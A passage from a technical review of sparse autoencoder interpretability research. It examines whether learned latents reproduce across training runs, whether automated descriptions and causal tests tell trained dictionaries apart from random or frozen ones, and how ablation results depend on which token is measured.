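The second test changed the training data. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across pairs of collections. They also tested principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. Usually about 1% of the principal components matched, and at most 15% did.

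PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate freely when the data change slightly. One of the five collections also contained the other four, so some comparisons involved shared texts. Even so, 26% is far above chance for directions in thousands of dimensions, so the latents cannot all be quirks of one dataset. Latents that were common in both collections were the most likely to match.

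The third test was for general features that disappear as an SAE gets wider and later return. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all words starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" or "as". At width 2,048, the corresponding latent responded to all the "ah" words but only 24 to 39% of the words in each of the other groups, which had their own latents. At width 131,072, a general latent responded to at least 93% of each group, alongside the specific latents. Across word prefixes, places and living things, the best single latent for a category was on average most accurate at the two largest widths, for both general and specific categories.

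But the limit on active latents (L0) also rose with width, from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the widest. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs a limit of 128 too, the general latent was no longer temporarily lost. The experiment is good evidence that too low an L0 can cause feature splitting and that a wide SAE can represent both levels, but it does not show that extra width alone brings a lost feature back.

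Peng and colleagues also decomposed latents, but they split a smaller SAE's latents into a larger one's, the reverse of what Leask and colleagues did. A latent for "transform" in the 4,096-latent SAE responded to questions about the Transformers film characters as well as to mathematics. They described its direction as a mixture of latents from the widest SAE, including separate ones for the word itself, the films and electrical transformers. Since a larger SAE's latents can be mixtures of a smaller one's, or the reverse, such a decomposition does not by itself establish which set is more basic.

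### Why the counts disagree

Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs from another seed. Their matches appear below with the results for Pythia, Llama and GPT-2.

| Activations | Width | Latents per dimension | What had to match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 43 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 32 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
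| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 21 | decoder | about 75% |
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 0.2 | decoder | 91.8% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 1.3 | decoder | 87.0% |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 11 | decoder | 54.5% |

Width explains much of the difference. The highest figure comes from an SAE with fewer latents than its activations have dimensions. At 32,768 latents, the Gemini result is not far from the 42% for Pythia, which was measured with a stricter rule. The share of latents that match falls as width increases, consistent with Paulo and Belrose's statement that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, but the number of matches rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856.

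Changing the seed left far fewer latents unmatched than changing the width in the smaller SAE, but nearly as many in the larger one. In the 512-latent Gemini SAE, only 8% of latents had no match under a new seed, but 41% lacked a match in at least one wider SAE. In the 32,768-latent SAE, 46% had no match under a new seed, and 52% lacked one in at least one of the two wider SAEs. Most of the smaller SAE's latents are therefore reproducible across seeds, but many are specific to its width or to its low limit on active latents.

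Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same matches with nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. But requiring the encoders to match can make a very large difference. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on handwritten digits in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. In one set-up, 48% of latents had a counterpart with a similar dictionary column, but only 1.7% were shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoders to match.

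The model and layer also affect reproducibility and can reverse the effect of width, so a single figure for all SAEs would mean little. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened their SAEs from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. In Gemma 2 2B, it stayed at or below about 4% at every width and layer they tried.

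### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents can have the same direction but activate on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing a latent changes a network in the same way as removing its match from another run. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a set of vectors. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and paired 128 latents from each SAE with their matches in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

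For each pair, Li subtracted the first latent's contribution at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the latent's match. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with an SAE half as wide. When the second SAE had random directions that training could not change, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, either.

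Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7. Of the pairs this similar, 59%, 79% and 89% passed in the three settings. The layer with the 12% result had few such pairs. Its SAEs also had about 552 latents active at a time, compared with 76 in the setting with the 70% result.

A formula from Li shows why a similarity of 0.7 is a lenient standard. At the layer where the latents are removed, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first, is

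1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of their dictionary columns, ρ measures how well their activations agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. To pass at this layer, a pair needs a value of at most 0.25. Even if the two latents are active in exactly the same pattern, so that ρ is 1, the lowest possible value is 1 − c². For c = 0.7 this is 0.51, and passing requires c to be at least 0.87. This comparison at the layer itself correctly predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs. Counts based on a cutoff of 0.7 therefore include many latents that could not replace each other.

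Li tested whether the second SAE had split the first latent's role among several of its own by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to the first latent's contribution. This raised the number of passes only slightly, from 304 to 345 in layer 6 of DINOv2. For pairs without a close match, the weighted sum passed at most 11 times in any setting. This limits what shared subspaces can explain, because another run's latents may cover the same directions without any weighted combination of them being active in the same pattern as the missing latent.

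These percentages may not carry over to language models. Li's SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, making about 80 passes over the same roughly one million vectors in DINOv2. The test used images that none of the SAEs had trained on.

### Making dictionaries more stable

The simplest way to get more reproducible latents is to choose another kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

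| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

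The old L1 penalty gave by far the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction at a given L0. BatchTopK performed almost identically to TopK. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k, fell between TopK and L1 in both stability and reconstruction. JumpReLU matched the explained variance of the least sparse TopK SAE with a third as many unstable latents, though it used slightly more active latents.

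Choosing an SAE for its stability could also lead to the wrong L0. The share of stable latents in the TopK SAEs fell as k rose from 32 to 80. Yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that latents mix features when L0 is below about 200, though in two other language models. So a very sparse SAE could be more reproducible because every run learns similar mixtures.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights in TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. This raised the proportion of surviving latents that counted as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule from under 2% to about 35%. But it also shut down about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 latents at a k of 40. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the proportion did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

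Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare it with an ordinary SAE of that size. Not all the surviving latents were easy to interpret. Of 300 sampled, 115 received no valid description, whereas all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE received one. For latents with descriptions, adding their directions during text generation moved the text towards the described concept in 13% of trials, up from 6%.

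Other methods have had clearer drawbacks. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the reconstruction loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This could reduce the number of unstable latents but made reconstruction substantially worse. They also tried archetypal SAEs, which tie the dictionary's directions to examples in the training data, but could not get competitive reconstruction on text.

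Pooling several runs avoided this loss. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average description score was higher (0.85 against 0.82), and its latents were slightly better at detecting known concepts. It scored slightly lower on two tests of removing concepts (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). An SAE built from the least recurrent latents gave worse reconstructions than one that started from random directions and had the same brief training.

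The main drawback of pooling is the extra computation, since researchers have to train several full SAEs to get one, although a modest number was enough. Some of the stability was also lost during the further training, when some of the selected latents moved towards directions that other runs find less often, so the ordinary loss still favours some unstable directions. Selecting by reappearance also discards any rare but real feature that each run finds only by chance.

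## Evidence from written descriptions, and random controls

Even a latent that appears in every training run may have no clear meaning, and the network may not use it. Researchers usually judge a latent's meaning by writing a description of it and testing that description. Many latents do well on these tests, but so do latents fitted to untrained networks and latents in partly random SAEs. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

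### A scale of claims

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation:

| Claim | What has to be true | A test that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | A probe does better than guessing |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder reads the feature's value accurately | A linear probe gets a high score |
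| Identification | We know the feature's direction, apart from its sign and length | Comparison with known directions in simulated data |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | Next-word predictions before and after the replacement |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Switching a latent off, or adding its direction |
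| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of new interventions | Predictions made before the intervention |

Claims at different levels of the scale don't always imply each other. For example, someone can read a feature's value without knowing its direction, and a reconstruction can preserve a network's behaviour without reproducing the steps that led to it.

Simulated recovery tests provide evidence of identification, meaning that the method finds the true features. Stability across runs provides less direct evidence of this, because every run can make the same mistake. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for "short", and the model's preference for the letter S fell. This is evidence of causal deployment, meaning that the model uses the latent to produce its output. Explained variance does not belong to any one level of evidence, because it does not measure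 what the network does with the reconstruction.

A successful description supports only the two lowest levels. A latent is a simple function of the activation vector, so if a description predicts when the latent is active, the activations must carry information about the described property. If the prediction is accurate, the SAE's encoder can also detect the property well. Neither result shows that the latent has the right direction or that later layers use it. Even an untrained network can meet the lowest level, because its activations depend on the text it processes.

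### Judgements by people

In a human rating, a person reads text examples that activate a latent and judges whether one idea covers them all. Ideally the rater doesn't know which method produced the latent. But people easily find patterns in unrelated examples, so a rating is more convincing if it includes a question with a right answer.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people find the topics learned by topic models coherent. These models describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. In the word-intrusion test, people saw five of a topic's most probable words mixed with one word that was improbable in that topic, and had to find the odd one out. This is easy if the topic is coherent, as with "salmon" among "judge", "court", "jury", "trial" and "lawyer". If it isn't, people can only guess, and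 will be right about one time in six. Topic models that predicted unseen documents better sometimes did worse on this test. Overfitting cannot explain that result, because the better predictions were for new documents.

Shi and colleagues draw a similar but weaker conclusion about SAEs from the Gated design. Raters found the latents of Gated SAEs about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, even though Gated SAEs reconstruct better.

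Korznikov and colleagues made a more informal comparison on CLIP, a model that represents images, by looking at the images that activated latents in trained SAEs and in SAEs with random weights. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Automatic descriptions

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, which is too many for people to read, so researchers usually have language models write and test the descriptions. This is called auto-interpretation. The version that Korznikov and colleagues used has four steps:

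1. Choose 200 latents at random, leaving out those that are almost never active.
2. For each latent, collect up to 15 of the text sequences that activate it most strongly, and ask a language model (GPT-4o-mini) for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Make a test set of 50 sequences that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random sequences that do not.
4. Give only the description to a second copy of the language model, which predicts whether each test sequence activates the latent.

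The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. An earlier method by Bills and colleagues (2023), which takes more compute, has the language model predict how strongly each token activates the latent. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so guessing gives about 0. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

Test results also depend on the choice of examples. A description based on the strongest activations may fit only those, and testing it only on the strongest activations would not reveal this. If the negative examples are random sequences, an overly broad description can also pass. For example, "terms related to measurements" could pass as the description of a latent that responds only to weights in kilograms, because few random sequences contain measurements of any kind.

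A balanced test set can also make a description look more precise than it is. Suppose a description matches 90% of the sequences that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't. It scores 0.90 on the balanced test. But if the latent activates on one in 100 sequences of ordinary text, only about 8% of the sequences the description matches will activate it.

### Descriptions of untrained networks

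If good descriptions reflect what a network has learned, an SAE fitted to an untrained network should get worse descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with two randomised copies. In one copy they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and in the other they replaced all but the trained vectors that represent each token.

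They also needed a case where descriptions should fail, so they replaced the trained model's token vectors with random ones, drawing a new vector every time a token appeared. No latent could reliably respond to the word "Tuesday", for example, because its vector was different each time.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 64 latents per dimension and an L0 of 32, then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. They scored descriptions by "fuzzing", in which a language model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges from the description whether those tokens activate the latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control with inconsistent token vectors were close to chance. The language model was therefore not simply finding a plausible description for any latent it was given. Reconstruction measures were also generally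 closer between the trained and random networks than between either network and this control.

The difference was larger in small models, where random networks scored relatively low. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose scores were higher for a trained one-layer model than for a random one. Outside language, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because many of its concepts are rare, which is an assumption behind sparse methods. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

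The latents of trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to describe, so a description score alone can fail to distinguish a latent that detects a word from one that represents a more abstract concept. But entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, since the latents in the case with inconsistent token vectors had high entropy without being abstract.

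A random network can preserve structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is sparse. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same sparse z still describes the data. If one entry of z indicates the word "Tuesday", an SAE may find a latent for it before or after the multiplication by W.

Random networks may also create apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed structured data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network and fitted SAEs to both the inputs and the outputs. The SAEs described the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise inputs at the same explained variance. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, which suggests that the network's output is fairly sparse whatever the input. Heap and colleagues do not know which effect matters more in language models.

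These results do not show that the SAEs overfitted. A "Tuesday" latent may correctly match a direction in the random network's activations and help describe many new sentences, so it can be recovered, reusable and interpretable even though the network never learned it. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find learned features in trained models, but they object to treating high average scores as proof and recommend comparing those scores with a random network's.

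Gerasimov and colleagues found hardly any stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights, although one might expect a latent for a common word to reappear in every run. This does not directly contradict the description results, because the two studies used different models and SAE settings, but it suggests that stability can distinguish trained networks from random ones in cases where description scores do not.

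### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder has random dictionary columns that never change, so training adjusts only the encoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random columns, but training can move each one as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
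- A frozen encoder has random encoder directions that never change, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues based the soft-frozen version on a suspicion that an SAE could do well with only small adjustments to random directions. They had seen one JumpReLU SAE in ordinary training reach an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of the steps, against 0.86 at the end, while most of its columns were still close to their random starting directions.

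They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. These are the average results of three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

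The probing test measures how accurately a single latent can detect a concept such as a profession or a programming language, where guessing scores 0.50. The editing test is meant to change one fact without changing others. For instance, it transfers some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

Auto-interpretation scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper reports both). With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Korznikov and colleagues picked such examples from the best-scoring latents, so the examples show that a partly random SAE can produce abstract latents, but not how often.

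No single restricted SAE matches the trained ones on every measure, so the paper's conclusion that restricted SAEs match trained ones is too strong. The headline probing score of 0.69, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder, which reconstructs far worse than the trained one. The other headline scores come from the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder, which gets only 0.66 for probing. When the probe can use five latents, the trained SAE's score rises to 0.85 and the soft-frozen one's only to 0.72.

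Korznikov and colleagues' own statistical tests also favour the trained SAEs. They made 30 comparisons on each measure, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The auto-interpretation scores came from a single run.

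Some of the near-ties in editing are uninformative. The score is the average of how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the restricted ones scored 0.49 to 0.51. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama had an explained variance of zero and performed exactly at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Only the results from layer 12 of Gemma are very informative, and there the frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is barely better than doing nothing.

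### What a partly random SAE can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the closest rival to a trained SAE, but it is much less random than its name suggests. Under the limit of 0.8, a column of length one can be

0.8r + 0.6v

where r is its random starting direction and v is any perpendicular direction of length one. Training can choose v freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so the column can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

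A column could match a feature exactly only if it started with a similarity of at least 0.8 to that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any column starting that close to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so exact matches are practically impossible. But 36% of each column's squared length can still be learned, so the good scores don't come from random directions alone.

Their tests with stricter limits show how much the learned part matters. At a limit of 0.95, only about 10% of the squared length can be learned, yet explained variance was 0.69 and the editing score was 0.68. With completely frozen columns drawn from the same uniform distribution, explained variance was 0.43 and the editing score was 0.56. The probing score was no better with the learned part, at 0.64 for the limit of 0.95 and 0.67 for the frozen columns.

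The soft-frozen SAE also learns its whole encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Auto-interpretation tests only this activity, not the direction the latent writes, so a soft-frozen latent can have an accurate description even if that direction is mostly random. On Shi and colleagues' scale, its score may support accessibility but not identification. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder may learn to choose suitable latents from a nearly random dictionary, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

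A frozen encoder has no such freedom, but it still reads the activations of a trained network. If an activation vector is a sum of features, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, then a random encoder direction w gives

w·x = a₁(w·f₁) + a₂(w·f₂) + …

The latent responds most strongly to features that happen to lie closest to w, so its strongest examples may share an obvious theme even though nobody trained w to find it. Any such theme comes from the network's training, not the SAE's. Weaker activations can come from many features adding up by chance, and should fit the description less well.

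Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE, repeating the runs and comparing each measure separately. A large advantage over the frozen versions would be better evidence of feature learning than a high score alone.

### Testing whether a description is specific

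A description should fit its own latent and not most of the others. A latent described as "pregnancy" should be active on text about pregnancy and inactive on text about allergies. If a test used only pregnancy text, a unit that is active on everything would also get a perfect score.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) compared the specificity of SAE latents, neurons and random directions. The task was to predict from a clinical trial's registered plan whether the trial would finish or stop early. The study used 65,536 latents from a public SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an equal number of random directions, and the layer's 4,096 neurons. For each set, a classifier selected the units most useful for the prediction, and a language model then named them.

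To name a unit, the language model read six passages that activated the unit most strongly and six that did not activate it, then suggested two names. Shen kept the name that worked better on a second set of passages and tested it on ten active and ten inactive passages from a third set. The test used the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. A name passed if it scored at least 0.7, which allows at most three mistakes in 20.

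| Test of the name | SAE latents | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the strongest activations | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Passed on weak and strong activations | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Correlation of predicted and actual activity | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

About half of the successful names for SAE latents failed once weaker activations were included, compared with four-fifths of those for random directions. We would expect this if random directions seem meaningful mainly in their strongest examples. In a second task, predicting the number of participants, 16% of SAE latents passed with weaker activations included, compared with 7% of both neurons and random directions. That task had only 28 neurons, so the difference between SAE latents and neurons could be due to chance.

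Shen also had the language model write new passages from each name. A unit counted as active on a passage if its activation exceeded half of its maximum on example passages. Neurons and random directions were active on 36 to 66% of passages written for a different unit's name, compared with 2 to 4% for SAE latents. So if a random direction is active on half of the passages written for its own name, that may not be evidence that the name fits, because the direction may be active on half of all passages.

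Part of this large difference may come from thresholds. The SAE has learned an offset for each latent that keeps it inactive on most text, while Shen's random directions have none, so about half of them have a positive output on any given token. A fairer comparison avoids thresholds by measuring how often a unit is more active on a passage written for its own name than on one written for another name. SAE latents scored 0.76, random directions 0.71 and neurons 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The advantage of SAE latents remained statistically significant but was much smaller.

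Shen also used human labels, so this test did not rely on a language model's descriptions. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse, in the entry criteria of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single unit on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. SAE latents detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons. Random directions may have beaten neurons because there were 16 times as many to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues distrust probing scores from large dictionaries for the same reason.

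Most SAE latents still had no reliable name. Of the 11,082 that Shen named across the whole dictionary, 1,772 (16%) passed a similar test with 12 passages. All the passages came from the entry criteria of clinical trials, so the inactive examples probably resembled the active ones more than random web text would. The same language model wrote and checked the names, so a name could pass because of an association that people would not recognise. About 15% of the names were near-duplicates, and a specificity test should not penalise a latent for responding to text written for another latent with the same meaning.

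Shen's random directions were completely untrained, so they are most similar to the frozen encoder. In both studies, some such units had convincing descriptions, but far fewer than trained latents did. Shen did not test a soft-frozen decoder. The encoder in that setup can still learn specific activation patterns, so its latents might pass a specificity test even though most of each decoder column's length is random.

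## Evidence from probing, interventions and practical use

An accurate description of a latent does not show that the network uses it or that it is useful in practice. Researchers test whether the network uses a latent by changing the latent and watching the network's output. Trained dictionaries usually do better than random ones in these tests, though sometimes only slightly. Researchers test whether latents are useful by comparing them with simpler tools on the same task. The simpler tools often do as well or better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

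### What probing, ablation and steering can show

Probing tests whether a classifier can predict a property of the input from activation vectors or latents. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they contain no information that the vector lacks. If a probe does better on latents, it must be because the information is in a form the probe can use more easily.

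Ablation subtracts a latent's contribution from the activation vector, as in Li's tests across seeds. A change in the output shows that the network is sensitive to the removed contribution, but not that the latent's description is right. A large enough change in almost any direction can also disrupt the output. A small effect is also ambiguous, because another latent may carry much of the same information.

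Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the network generates text. It can show that the direction pushes the output towards a concept. But the added amount may be far larger than any that occurs naturally, so the network may not normally use the direction this way.

Controls make these tests more informative. For example, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latent for "short", then repeated the ablation without one part of the latent's direction, and so traced the effect to that part.

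### When a random direction works as well

In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether suppressing a latent can stop a language model from revealing personal data. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented clinical notes that ended with a name, patient ID, phone number and email address. They then fitted SAEs to three layers of each model. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer and data type, they chose the latent whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct data.

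The intervention subtracted twice the latent's contribution, which reverses it instead of just removing it. As a control, Lee and colleagues made a change of the same size at the same tokens in a random direction.

Seventeen of the 36 latents worked by the usual standard, a drop in log-probability. Only one also moved the correct tokens well down the model's ranking and had at least five times the effect of the random direction on both measures. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random directions had a larger effect than the chosen latent for all four types of data. For names in that layer, Lee and colleagues also tried 20 directions from the same SAE's dictionary, and all 20 suppressed the data more than the chosen latent did, so the result was not just because random directions are unlike anything the network normally computes.

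The successful latent suppressed names in Llama 3.1 8B, with an effect about 2,000 times that of the random direction. None of 20 other directions from its dictionary had a similar effect. The model's accuracy on two medical tests and one general test changed by at most one point, whereas suppressing names with the chosen latents in two other models lowered it by 12 to 34 points. So an SAE can contain a latent with a specific effect, but a fall in log-probability is a poor criterion for finding it.

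Lee and colleagues also chose 150 latents by how often they were active just before the personal data, and report that 97% of them were indistinguishable from random directions. This figure overstates the failure. Their score measures how much of the text's effect on the model remains after an ablation, and they call a latent indistinguishable if its score is between half and twice that of a random direction. If neither ablation does anything, the scores are the same. Even a latent that removed 40% of the effect would count as indistinguishable from a random direction that removed none.

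### Where to measure an ablation

Researchers usually ablate a latent on the token where it is most active, though it may be active on hundreds of tokens. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the dictionary. Two SAEs can contain nearly the same latent but have it peak on different tokens, so a measured difference between the SAEs may actually be a difference between the tokens.

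Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same random starting point, changing a single training choice in five of them. Two of these SAEs gave the same token for only 13.9% of latents, compared with 3.5% by chance. Agreement was rarer with more text because there were more tokens to choose from. For Google's public SAEs on the same model, agreement was 30 to 48% of matched latents, depending on the pair. Even when the two latents had almost the same direction, agreement reached only about 60%.

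A latent's measured effect depends heavily on the choice of token. In one analysis, differences between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE accounted for 67% of the total variation in measured effects. When Noël measured each SAE at its own tokens, 7.6% of the variation appeared to come from differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents. At shared tokens, this fell to about zero. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to either 2.4% or 6.3%, depending on how Noël chose the shared tokens. After this check, Noël withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that causal importance is not a property of a latent at all.

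Adjusting for the size of an intervention can also reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with similarly rare latents in a random one. Ablating the trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of ablating the random ones. Dividing each effect by the size of the change to the activation vector raised the ratio to 1.69.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

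With this correction for size, latents in Noël's ordinary trained SAE had 2.10 times the effect of latents in an untrained dictionary (95% interval 1.84 to 2.42). They had only 1.19 times the effect (1.02 to 1.39) of latents in an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder, whose columns must stay close to their random starting directions. Noël concludes that most of the advantage comes from training the encoder. But training can still change a substantial part of each soft-frozen column, so this comparison does not fully separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's.

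The advantage over soft-frozen decoders also varied with the set-up. When the SAEs differed only in how far their decoder columns could move, the ratio was 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) if columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. It was 1.36 (1.24 to 1.58) if they had to keep at least 0.9, which leaves less room to learn. Across all comparisons with differently trained SAEs, the ratio ranged from 1.01 to 2.30. These SAEs trained on only 12 million tokens, so longer training might widen the gap. Noël also seems to have measured the 2.10 and 1.19 ratios at each latent's own strongest tokens, a practice the paper criticises.

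Latents differ widely in the size of their effects, which an average does not show. In nine of Google's public SAEs, the strongest 5% of sampled latents produced between 36% and 73% of the total effect. The strongest latent that Noël found mainly makes the model output the letter "k", so a large causal effect does not guarantee that a latent represents an interesting concept.

Sarkar and Deka used a faster method to count latents that affect the output. They multiplied each latent's strength by the rate at which a small change in it would change the output, then averaged the size of this product over many inputs. They set the threshold so that 2% of the 16,384 latents in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, or 328, counted as causal. Using the same threshold, they then replaced or rearranged parts of the SAE:

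| SAE | Latents counted as causal |
|---|---|
| Trained | 328 |
| Random decoder | 225 |
| Trained decoder with its columns shuffled | 170 |
| Random encoder | 3,040 |

Replacing or rearranging the trained decoder's directions lowered the count, so those directions clearly matter. But shuffling the decoder still left about half the count, and using a random encoder raised it ninefold. A high count is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the network's causal features.

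Sarkar and Deka interpret the random-encoder result as showing that the trained encoder mainly suppresses latents. They note that nearly all latents (16,367) were active at some point with the random encoder. But this was also true of the trained SAE (15,973), so the two probably differed in how often or how strongly their latents were active.

The fast method's ranking agreed well with one obtained by exchanging activations between inputs (a correlation of 0.84), but poorly with one obtained by setting latents to zero (0.36). The researchers' main claim was that the number of causal latents grows much more slowly than the number of active ones as an SAE gets wider. In SAEs 64 times as wide, the causal count rose 4.4-fold and the active count 15.6-fold. But with a threshold ten times lower, the causal count rose 21-fold. They report that their planned check on the threshold failed.

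Which latents count as causal also depends on the text. In a different model, other researchers had linked 56 latents to subject–verb agreement. On sentences that tested agreement, 55 of these were in the top 5% of latents, but on general text only about 4% of them were.

### A test on a known circuit

A computation that is already understood gives a clearer standard for judging learned features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the network that detect which name is repeated and where, then copy the other name.

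Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the two first appear. They built a reference dictionary from these labels. The direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation vector over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. To change the other name from Mary to Anna, they subtracted the Mary direction and added the Anna direction. In over 80% of cases, the network gave the same answer after such an edit as it did with activations from a real sentence that had the new attribute, so simple directions can be used to edit these attributes in this network.

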